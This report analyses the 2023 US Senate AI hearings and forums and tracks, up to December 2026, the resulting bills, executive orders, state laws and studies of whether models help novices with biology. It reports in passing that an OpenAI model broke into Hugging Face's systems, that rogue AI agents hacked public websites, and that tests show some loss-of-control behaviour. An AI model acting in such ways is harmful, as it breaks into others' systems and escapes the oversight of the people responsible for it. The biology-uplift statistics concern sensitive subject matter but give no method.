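Klobuchar, who chaired the Senate Rules Committee, which handles election law, asked how to stop fake videos of candidates. She didn't think a small label at the end of a video would be enough. Russell suggested a big red frame around any machine-made image. Bengio said that many countries ban political advertising for a period before an election, and that the penalties for counterfeiting people should be at least as high as those for counterfeiting money.

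Klobuchar said small banks had told her they were worried about criminals imitating a grandchild's voice to get money from a grandparent. Amodei said that such scams were already illegal but that he would support stronger protections. She also asked why researchers needed access to social media companies' data. Russell said his group had negotiated with one large platform for three years, but the platform backed out at the end. When he told an official at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the official said Russell was about the tenth person with the same story.

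Blackburn asked Russell about privacy and whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself. He said it wasn't. He wanted a guarantee that AI systems would forget what users told them, and he warned that laws mean little if nobody enforces them. He estimated that telemarketers' robocalls broke federal law hundreds of billions of times a year. Blackburn then spoke up for Tennessee's musicians. She said the singer Martina McBride had to refresh a country playlist on Spotify 13 times before it offered a song by a woman.

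The senators were already writing bills or hearing from voters on most of these subjects. But Bengio could have used Blackburn's point to Amodei that nobody had meant social media to harm children, and that Congress was now trying to deal with uses its makers had never expected.

### Counting the questions

To check how much of the July questioning was about catastrophe, this report counts the questions in the Senate Judiciary Committee record. It counts one each time a senator raised a new subject with the witnesses, and leaves out follow-ups on the same subject, statements, rhetorical questions and the invitation to make closing comments. This gives 21 questions.

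| Subject | Questions | Asked by |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe or loss of control | 4 | Blumenthal 4 |
| General rules for the industry | 4 | Blumenthal 3, Hawley 1 |
| Privacy, personal data and creative work | 3 | Blackburn 2, Hawley 1 |
| Elections | 2 | Blumenthal 1, Klobuchar 1 |
| Scams and stolen likenesses | 2 | Klobuchar 2 |
| Power of large technology companies | 2 | Hawley 2 |
| China, Taiwan and foreign competitors | 2 | Blumenthal 1, Hawley 1 |
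| Researchers' access to social media data | 1 | Klobuchar 1 |
| Data workers in Kenya | 1 | Hawley 1 |
| **Total** | **21** | Blumenthal 9, Hawley 6, Klobuchar 4, Blackburn 2 |

The first row contains four questions, 19 percent of the total. Senators asked whether countermeasures against superhuman AI were possible, whether the law should require "safety brakes" that can shut a system down, what Auto-GPT showed about that danger, and whether people who test models for dangers such as biological weapons should need qualifications.

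Some of these choices are debatable. Counting Auto-GPT as part of the question on safety brakes would leave three out of 20 questions, or 15 percent. Blumenthal's questions about reporting accidents and about open-weight models also touched on severe dangers, and including them would make it six out of 21, or 29 percent. Under either count, Blumenthal asked all the questions about severe dangers. His office's summary of his questions puts election security first, and only one of its six headings is about rogue AI.

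The count leaves out the opening statements and the answers, so it understates how much of the hearing was about catastrophe. All three witnesses answered the question about countermeasures at length, and Amodei brought up his two-to-three-year forecast when Hawley asked about Taiwan.

Selected quotations alone could give the opposite impression. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for AI safety rules, commended the witnesses and senators for their "substantive discussion of existential risks" in *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023). It quoted Blumenthal five times and Hawley twice, but both quotations from Hawley were about corporate power and whether the Senate would act. It did not quote Klobuchar or Blackburn, although it mentioned that the hearing had covered privacy, misinformation and jobs.

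### Empty seats at the forums

More than 65 senators attended the first forum, but Miller lists only six at the eighth, on doomsday scenarios. The November sessions on jobs and high-impact uses had also drawn mostly staff, so the drop isn't good evidence that senators cared less about catastrophe than about other subjects. The first forum also had Musk and Zuckerberg, and the eighth took place while Congress was finishing its annual defense bill and arguing about spending. Still, about 94 senators missed the only forum at which Bengio, Russell and Bourgon could argue about doomsday with Ng and Casado.

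Venkatasubramanian, a guest at the second forum in October, told VentureBeat that the senators seemed to want to act soon. Another guest was pleased to hear "firm and persuasive objections" to a federal agency that would license all AI.

After the eighth forum, Young told reporters that it would be easy to sort risks into "doomsday level" and everything else, but that there were many gradations in between. The Washington Examiner reported that he wanted a vocabulary and a method for measuring them. This was sensible, since guests that morning had put the risk anywhere from zero to double digits, but it also put off deciding what to do in the meantime.

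Schumer told Axios that some guests were less worried about catastrophe than he had expected, but he did not name them. Kaplan may have been one, though this is a guess based on his having written that making AI safe might turn out to be easy, and Bourgon certainly was not. If Schumer left feeling calmer, it may have been because some guests from AI companies sounded more moderate than he had expected, not because anyone had answered Bourgon's argument.

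The hosts were vague about their next steps. Rounds said they were considering "five or six" bills but would not name any, because he wanted the committees to feel that the ideas were their own. He wasn't worried that the European Union was about to finish its AI Act first, because he thought strict European rules would drive developers to the United States. He did not want American rules to drive them to America's adversaries. Schumer was more definite about national security. After the afternoon forum on that subject, he said there was agreement that the country needed to invest more in AI for defense.

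### Did catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Raji and Venkatasubramanian had warned in October that talk of catastrophe would draw lawmakers away from harms that AI was already causing. Venkatasubramanian said Congress had a very limited attention span for technology and would probably act only once, so its choice of subject mattered. Jeffrey Hiday, a spokesperson for RAND, answered that analysts could and should discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. That is true of analysts, but it doesn't quite answer Venkatasubramanian's point about the limited attention of Congress.

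If any topic was crowded out at the May and July hearings, it was catastrophic risk. In July, about four-fifths of the questions were about something else, even though all three witnesses and the chair feared a catastrophe. The imbalance was greater in May. Near the end of that hearing, Marcus remarked that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk".

Raji had named four present harms: bias, misinformation, threats to copyright and loss of privacy. In July, senators asked about the last three but not about racial bias or unfair decisions in hiring, lending or policing. The closest they came to bias was Blackburn's complaint about women on Spotify. In May, by contrast, Alex Padilla of California had asked how AI companies would treat people who speak languages other than English, and Booker had mentioned biased algorithms. So Raji was right that one important harm got very little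 attention in July. But senators asked only four questions about catastrophe, and many more about elections, China, corporate power and musicians.

The count is a limited test because it covers one afternoon in public, while much of the work on legislation happens in private. It also can't show what senators would have asked a different panel. If Blumenthal had replaced one of the three witnesses with an expert on discrimination, a senator would probably have asked about it, so the choice of witnesses may itself have crowded out the subject.

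By June 2024, a handful of lawmakers planned to press the issue of AI's threat to humans because a bipartisan Senate report had "largely sidestepped" it, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024).

Survey experiments also count against the charge. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. Participants remained more concerned about the immediate harms.

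This is useful evidence about worry, but people can worry more about one harm without worrying less about another. A senator with seven minutes for questions can't add a subject without dropping another, and a committee has limited hearing days and staff to draft bills. Reading a few headlines is also very different from months of meetings with fellows, lobbyists and company heads. A senator could become more worried about both kinds of harm and still write a bill about only one. A better way to test Venkatasubramanian's argument would be to follow the same committees for several years and see whether they held fewer hearings and wrote fewer bills on discrimination as they spent more time on catastrophe.

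## What became of the proposals in Congress?

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring anyone to license, test or recall a frontier model. Some of the witnesses' requests had become bills, and a few had taken effect without Congress, through state laws, presidential orders and companies' promises to the White House. The 2023 testimony had less influence on these outcomes than the dates might suggest, because senators had often favored a measure before a witness asked for it, and by 2026 they were mostly reacting to newer events.

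### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley announced a short framework for an AI law on 8 September 2023, about six weeks after the July hearing. Its first goal was a licensing system run by an independent oversight body, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Developers would have to register sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses such as face recognition. To hold a license, they would have to manage risks, test models before release and report harmful incidents, and the oversight body could audit them.

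The other four parts covered legal accountability, national security, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. People would be able to sue AI companies for harm, and Section 230 would not protect the companies from those lawsuits. Export controls would keep advanced models and chips from reaching China and Russia. Users would have a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system.

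Nearly every item had a supporter among the witnesses. Altman, Bengio and Russell had asked for licensing, Amodei had asked for testing, and Russell had also asked for the right to know. All three July witnesses had agreed that companies should report serious failures. CSET pointed out that its director, Dewey Murdick, had told the House in June that the country might need a new agency "to license AI software".

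But the senators had already wanted much of this. Before the July witnesses spoke, Blumenthal told them that he favored an agency and was considering licenses and tests. Hawley had published his own principles in early June, which included licenses for generative AI, a right to sue and a ban on helping China develop AI. The July witnesses therefore mostly strengthened an existing plan. The May hearing is more likely to have changed something, because Hawley spent it doubting that any agency could resist the industry and endorsed licensing about three weeks later. But Alstott's draft had reached some 40 staffers by then, and nobody has shown which argument persuaded Hawley. The framework still reflected his doubts in its strict conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff.

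The senators' framework left out several requests that only the witnesses had made: funding for the science of testing, countermeasure laboratories and automatic recall.

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, but the two senators did not turn the whole framework into a bill. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, describes the framework as not enacted. One part did reach the Senate floor, as a bill the pair had introduced in June 2023 to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230. In December Hawley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked it.

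### Biden's order and the chip rules

President Biden issued the first binding federal rule on frontier models. His order of 30 October 2023 called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations of AI systems" (Federal Register, 2023). Developers who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold above any model then on the market, had to tell the government about it and share their test results, but the order did not require anyone to get permission to release a model.

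The order resembled what Amodei had requested, but his testimony probably did not cause it. The White House had announced the companies' promises on testing four days before he testified, so it was already working on the subject. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The AI Safety Institute remained in place, and in June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

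Chip controls are an even clearer case of coincidence, because the Biden administration first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, nine months before Amodei asked Congress to secure the supply chain. It tightened the rules a year later, and in January 2025 it issued a broader rule that also covered the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025. In December it moved further from Amodei's position by saying it would let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to China.

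### The forum hosts' roadmap

The forum hosts released their roadmap on 15 May 2024. It was 31 pages long and consisted mostly of requests to Senate committees (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*).

The hosts encouraged companies to test their systems for possible harms and not to release any that failed to meet industry standards. They asked the committees to work out when the law should require an evaluation before release, and to consider "a resilient risk regime" based on what systems can do, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *All-In on AI* (2024). Amodei had asked Congress to keep models that failed testing off the market. The hosts left that decision to the companies, which would also have a large say in the industry standards.

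The U.S. Senate's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* (2024) gave long-term risk a few lines. It recommended that committees consider rules that took account of "short-, medium-, and long-term risks", and use rough proxies where nobody could yet measure a capability directly. It also called for a better definition of AGI, an estimate of its likelihood and danger, and a policy based on the answers.

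These passages are more clearly tied to the testimony than anything else in this section, because the hosts wrote them to sum up the forums. Omaar had proposed an institute to define AGI, Bengio had defended computation as a rough sign of danger, and Young had left the eighth forum wanting a way to measure risks. But the hosts chose the requests that both sides could accept. Even people who put the risk at zero could agree to define a term. The hosts left out Bourgon's licensing office.

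They were much more definite about money. They wanted Congress to spend $32 billion a year on AI research outside defense, according to Mintz's *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda Calling for $32 Billion* (2024). A national commission had proposed that level in 2021, so the forums at most revived it. The money was for AI research in general, with no fixed share for safety, whereas Bengio had asked for safety spending to match spending on capabilities. For comparison, Congress gave the AI Safety Institute up to $10 million for 2024.

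*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) describes a mostly hostile reaction, though Krishna of IBM praised the document. Civil-society groups, including the AI Now Institute and Accountable Tech, argued in a "shadow report" that the senators had listened too much to industry and offered too little on civil rights, privacy and workers. Safety advocates were politer. The Future of Life Institute (2024) called the senators' efforts commendable but said that regulation of the highest-risk systems was urgent. The two camps had argued throughout 2023 about which harms should take priority, but both now complained that the senators had proposed too few binding rules.

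Schumer answered that AI was changing too quickly for regulation to be easy and that the group had not wanted to rush. He said the committees should pass bills as they became ready instead of waiting for one that covered everything. The speed of change is a fair reason not to write detailed safety standards into law, but it doesn't explain why the hosts could not ask for something simpler, such as requiring companies to run the tests whose results Biden's order made them report. Bourgon had pointed out in December that the order didn't require the tests themselves.

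Few of the bills became law. One of the more relevant was the TEST AI Act, which Senator Luján's office (2023) had promoted. It would have had the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Department of Energy build facilities for testing AI systems. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it in July 2024, but it went no further that year. Congress did not provide the $32 billion either, because the spending law of March 2025 mostly continued existing budgets. In January 2026, the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026) still described renewing the main law on federal AI research as future work.

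### Romney's framework on extreme risks

In April 2024, a month before the roadmap, Senators Mitt Romney (R-Utah), Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island), Jerry Moran (R-Kansas) and Angus King (I-Maine) sent the forum hosts a much stricter plan. It dealt only with the danger that AI might help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put controls at three points:

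- Sellers and renters of large amounts of AI hardware would report big transactions and check who their customers were.
- Developers would notify the government when they built such a model, and protect it from theft.
- Developers would need a license before release, with stricter conditions for riskier models.

The senators left open whether an existing department, a coordinating body or a new agency should be in charge.

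On 19 December 2024 the four and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models before release. The bill had no realistic chance of passing because that Congress ended, and Romney retired, two weeks later.

The link to the witnesses is stronger here than for most bills. Hassan and Romney had led the September 2023 hearing at which Alstott warned about biological dangers and asked for rules on large computing clusters, and both later sponsored a bill with rules on hardware. But Romney was already frightened before Alstott spoke, so the hearing may have influenced his choice of remedy more than his level of concern. The plan took up the warnings about misuse in detail and did not list, among its four dangers, a model escaping its makers' control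 without anyone wanting a weapon.

### Altman's reversal

On 8 May 2025, almost two years after he proposed a licensing agency, Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee. Cruz, now its chair, asked how harmful it would be for America to follow the European Union and create a heavy-handed system of government approval before release. Altman replied that it would be "disastrous". He preferred a single, light-touch federal framework.

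Altman did not use his answer to Cruz to defend the version of licensing he had proposed, although requiring a license before a model's release means requiring government approval. Senators who wanted licensing had lost their best-known supporter in the industry. But Cruz's question was loaded, and someone could oppose a heavy-handed system while favoring a narrow one. Even in 2023, Altman had warned that licensing might slow American companies and help China.

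His change of mind doesn't show that the 2023 proposal was insincere, because he had new reasons to drop it as well as a commercial one. The Trump administration was hostile to regulation, and Chinese models had improved. But his reversal suggests that Congress should have acted while it had his support in 2023, since nothing bound him to maintain it.

### The fight over state laws

Two weeks after that hearing, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Cruz led the effort in the Senate. Supporters argued that companies could not follow 50 sets of rules, while opponents objected to removing state laws without a federal replacement. In June, Amodei wrote in the New York Times that a ten-year ban was too blunt and asked for a federal transparency standard.

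Marsha Blackburn negotiated a shorter ban with Cruz, then turned against it because she worried that it would block laws such as Tennessee's, which protects musicians from AI imitations. On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt, through the annual defense bill, failed that December, and Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

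The state laws turned part of what the witnesses wanted into binding rules. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require leading developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that Anthropic helped to pass both, along with a law in Illinois. He had testified in 2023, but he exerted this influence two years later, through his company's lobbying in the states.

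### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Blumenthal and Hawley announced a new AI bill on 29 September 2025, the day California's governor signed SB 53. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) reported that it would set up an evaluation program at the Department of Energy. The program would test models trained with more than 10^26 operations and collect data on the likelihood of serious incidents, including loss of control and use by an enemy.

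The department would have 90 days to start the program, and a developer that refused to take part would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Within about a year, the department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include nationalization as an option for artificial superintelligence.

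Accounts differ on how close this comes to licensing. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described a ban on release until a model met the bill's safety criteria. The sponsors' announcement from Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), described a requirement that developers submit information before release. The bill's wording is closer to the second account. It bars developers from releasing a model unless they take part in the program and hand over what the department asks for, which can include the model itself. A developer that cooperated fully could apparently release a model that had done badly in the tests. Amodei's 2023 proposal was stricter on that point.

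The bill was also narrower than the senators' 2023 framework, with no independent agency and no right to sue. But it added loss of control, which the framework had not mentioned. Bengio and Russell may deserve some credit for this because they had warned the same two senators about that risk, although many other people had done so by 2025. None of the July witnesses had suggested the Energy Department. Luján's office had argued for it in October 2023, saying that no other agency had the computing power and data to build and test advanced systems.

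The Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* went to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. A year later, it had not had a vote.

### Licensing without a law

In 2026 the executive branch again acted before Congress. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump canceled a May signing event for a new AI order because he disliked its text and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. He signed a version on 2 June without a ceremony. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) describes it as an order to protect computer systems and American technology and reduce burdensome regulation.

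The order set up an officially voluntary review of frontier models. By October, Conner (2026) was calling it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. He noted that the administration had not published the framework behind it, so outsiders could not tell which models the review covered.

If Conner is right, the most disputed request of 2023, licensing, was partly met under a president who opposed regulation. But the result lacked most of what the witnesses had wanted from a license. Altman and Bengio had proposed public rules and independent audits, and a company can't easily appeal against a framework that nobody outside can read. Officials were worried about cybersecurity that spring, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, and there is no sign that the 2023 testimony influenced them.

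### New bills after a real incident

Congress began to act after an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts open-weight models. The incident prompted House members to propose a bill in July 2026 that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Russell had asked for a kill switch in his testimony three years earlier and had named breaking into other computers as a reason to use it.

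*House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, June 2026) describes another House bill, which would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. By September, members had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

That month, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products might threaten human existence. Hawley and Blumenthal used the warnings to press for a vote on their evaluation bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes a letter in which they wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". In 2023 they had relied on forecasts, but in this letter they cited groups of rogue AI agents that had hacked public websites.

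Senate negotiators were meanwhile drafting a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Republican leaders resisted the proposals. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act before its recess, which lasted until after the November election. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus among lawmakers.

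### The White House accord

Two weeks after that remark, on 29 September, Trump announced a voluntary safety agreement with six companies. The heads of Nvidia, Google, Meta and Anthropic signed it, as did Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It calls on developers of frontier models to do four things, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*:

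- track what their models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, and block misuse such as cyberattacks
- give a dedicated team responsibility for these controls
- hire an outside auditor to check that the controls work
- form an independent board committee to oversee the team and read the auditor's reports

Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had also made the July 2023 commitments. The accord is more specific than those commitments, since anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but it is no easier to enforce. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. The White House later told developers to hire their auditors by 31 December.

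The accord provides a weak form of the outside checks that Altman, Bengio and Marcus had all asked for in 2023. Amodei is the only July witness who signed it, and he signed as head of a company that was already bringing in outside evaluators.

### Amodei in 2023 and 2026

Amodei's requests changed twice. In July 2023 he wanted a law to keep models off the market until they passed tests. By 2025 Anthropic was supporting laws that only required disclosure. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so early rules might have created paperwork and missed the real dangers. He wrote that advocates had asked for what felt like "all that was possible".

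This is a reasonable defense of the 2025 position, but it leaves out his own 2023 testimony, in which he told the senators that the science of testing was in its infancy and still asked for mandatory tests.

In June 2026 Amodei went back to asking for a power to block releases. Anthropic's proposal from the same month, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, supplied much of the detail missing in 2023. Independent evaluators would review developers' tests for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research. Penalties would depend on a company's worldwide revenue. In 2023 he had treated loss of control as a distant problem and suggested no penalties.

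The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and only if the developer earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. These limits address much of the old complaint that Anthropic wanted rules to crush start-ups. But they would also exempt a smaller company that trained an equally dangerous model.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down and linked to his 2023 testimony as an example of the regulation Anthropic had long supported. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), his outline for legislation, lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and control over the overall pace of the frontier.

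Only the second of these was a main request in 2023. He accepted a slowdown then as a possible side effect of testing, but now he wanted one for its own sake, though he still rejected a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He also wanted any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

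Anthropic adopted a version of the speed limit itself. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that the law Amodei proposes would require 60 to 90 days. The company therefore volunteered for less than a quarter of the wait it thinks the law should require. Its delay of at least six weeks to its next model was better evidence of good faith, as Amodei said this was costly when rivals were only months behind.

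The outline met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

### The bills of December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three bills on frontier models that were under discussion in the first week of December. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

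Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Of the three, it is the closest to what Altman proposed in May 2023 and called disastrous two years later. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would rely on independent organizations to do the checking.

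The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models even before internal use. The government could limit how fast a developer's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of the work. Developers would be liable when a model harmed outsiders in ways nobody intended. Hashim and colleagues considered it the strongest of the three proposals and the only bipartisan one. Its only Republican sponsor was Celeste Maloy of Utah. They objected mainly that most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

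Amodei's outline also includes evaluators inside companies and limits on speed. He published it only days before the draft, so it can't have inspired much of the text, but he had already proposed embedded evaluators in September. A connection to his 2023 testimony is harder to see, since he asked for neither measure then.

The other four sponsors named on the three bills are Democrats, and their party will control Congress from January 2027. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that preventing such harms is one of the party's goals. Trump could still veto any bill.

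### Where each request stood

| Request | Main supporters in 2023 | Status in early December 2026 | Link to the testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Altman, Bengio, Russell | No statute; MONITOR Act pending; Conner calls the federal review de facto licensing | Possible for the 2023 framework, not visible for the 2026 review |
| New agency | Altman, Marcus, Bengio, Russell | None; three bills would put a regulator in the Commerce Department | Weak, since Blumenthal wanted an agency before the July hearing |
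| Testing before release | Amodei, Altman, Marcus | No federal requirement; Trump revoked Biden's reporting rule; companies have promised outside audits | Direct in the roadmap, which only encouraged tests |
| Recall or shutdown | Russell | Pending in House "kill switch" proposals and the SAFE draft | Same idea, but an OpenAI incident prompted the July 2026 bill |
| Incident reporting | All three July witnesses | Binding in California and New York; federal bills pending | Through Anthropic's later lobbying in the states |
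| Liability | Bengio; Hawley among the senators | Cruz blocked the Section 230 bill; SAFE draft pending | Weak, since Hawley already favored lawsuits |
| Chip controls | Matheny, Amodei | In force since October 2022, partly loosened in 2025 | None for the original rules, which came first |
| Research money | Amodei, Bengio | Congress did not fund the roadmap's $32 billion a year | Weak, since the figure dates from 2021 |

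## How have the 2023 forecasts held up?

Amodei's biology forecast at the July Senate hearing has held up fairly well, although its timing was probably a little early. The witnesses' warnings about the 2024 elections were mostly too gloomy. Nobody can score Bengio's forecast of human-level AI yet, because its range runs to about 2043.

The quotations in the table come from the written statements and the Senate Judiciary Committee record.

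| Forecast in 2023 | It would be right if | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: a "substantial risk" that models could fill in "all the missing pieces" of a biological attack by 2025 or 2026 | A model without safeguards could give a beginner the missing knowledge | Not met in mid-2025; partly met in 2026, by Anthropic's own judgment |
| Bengio: human-level AI within "a few years to a couple of decades" | A system matched people at most cognitive tasks by about 2043 | Still open |
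| Amodei: tools like Auto-GPT "may be a taste of the future" | Agents became effective at acting on the internet | Right |
| Bengio: loss of control in "as little as a few years" | People could no longer correct or stop a system with unintended aims | Has not happened, but tests show some of the behavior he described |
| Russell: disinformation tailored "for a million people before lunch" | Such campaigns measurably affected voters in 2024 | Feasible, but no measured effect on the result |
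| Amodei: open-weight models on "a very dangerous path" | Powerful models spread without controls and caused serious harm | Right about the spread; no known mass-casualty harm |

### What would count as right about biology

Amodei's forecast of two to three years meant July 2025 to July 2026, though he also gave 2024 some chance. He predicted an ability, so the forecast could come true without an attack. Because he assumed no suitable safeguards, the fairest test uses a model with its safeguards switched off. If beginners using such a model were still stuck at the end of 2026, his forecast was wrong.

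The first controlled studies appeared in January 2024. Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND had small teams plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. Experts who graded the plans found no statistically significant difference in how workable they were. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. So the earliest date in Amodei's forecast seems to have passed without the danger he described.

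In May 2025, 22 months after the hearing, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against helping people develop biological and other weapons of mass destruction. The company called this a precaution, because it had not shown that the model was dangerous enough to need the protections but could no longer rule that out. OpenAI took a similar step that July with its ChatGPT agent. These decisions are only weak evidence for the forecast, since a careful company might act well before the danger is real.

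### Beginners in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind, which ran from June to August 2025, about two years after Amodei testified. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks. Together, the tasks resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety filters, so the trial tested roughly the condition in Amodei's forecast.

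Four of the people with models (5.2 percent) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of those without them (6.6 percent). Models apparently had not filled in all the missing pieces. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

But so few people finished that the trial would probably have missed even a true doubling of the success rate. There were also signs of modest help. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit.

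Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based work in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave novices eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four sets that experts had also attempted, novices with LLMs beat experts without them.

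The comparison with experts is less impressive than it sounds because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The sample was also small. Ten people without science backgrounds answered the written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 others mostly did one programming task each. Still, a fourfold difference is hard to dismiss. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that people with more practice could get more help from them.

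The two studies are largely compatible, because someone can know the right answer and still ruin the experiment. The laboratory trial measured both knowledge and execution, while Amodei's forecast was mainly about knowledge, including practical knowledge. Zhang and colleagues' results therefore support part of his forecast, but not the claim that models would supply everything an attacker lacked.

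In November 2026, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio re-examined the laboratory trial to find out why models had helped so little. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) read the participants' conversations and notebooks. For one task, the original analysis had counted 56 participants with models as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21 percent) succeeded, so it looked as if poor laboratory technique had stopped most of the rest. The notebooks showed that just 29 had used the right materials and method, and the success rate among those 29 was 41 percent.

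Bad advice from the models had therefore caused some of the failures that people had blamed on inexperience. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The 41 percent figure may be too high for everyone else, since people who planned well may also have been better at laboratory work. A new trial with 2026 models would be much better evidence than old transcripts.

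### The models of 2026

Anthropic's judgments moved closer to Amodei's forecast during 2026. In June, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In September, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic thought, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

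A person with a basic technical background is close to the kind of attacker Amodei had in mind. But "meaningfully help" is a weaker claim than filling in every missing piece, and Amodei, who made the forecast, runs the company making the judgment. Outside reviewers at MCNAIR asked Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run larger trials with people and conduct independent risk assessments. The newest automated test they knew of for the higher threshold dated from May. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worried that Anthropic had narrowed its definition of that threshold to whether a model could substitute for scarce experts, which leaves out other ways a model might help.

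British officials were more cautious about what AI could already do. The head of MI5, the domestic security service, warned on 13 October 2026 that AI could change the threat from biological weapons (EconoTimes, *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks*, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute had found that models were getting better at biology questions but still struggled to complete a DNA design task from start to finish.

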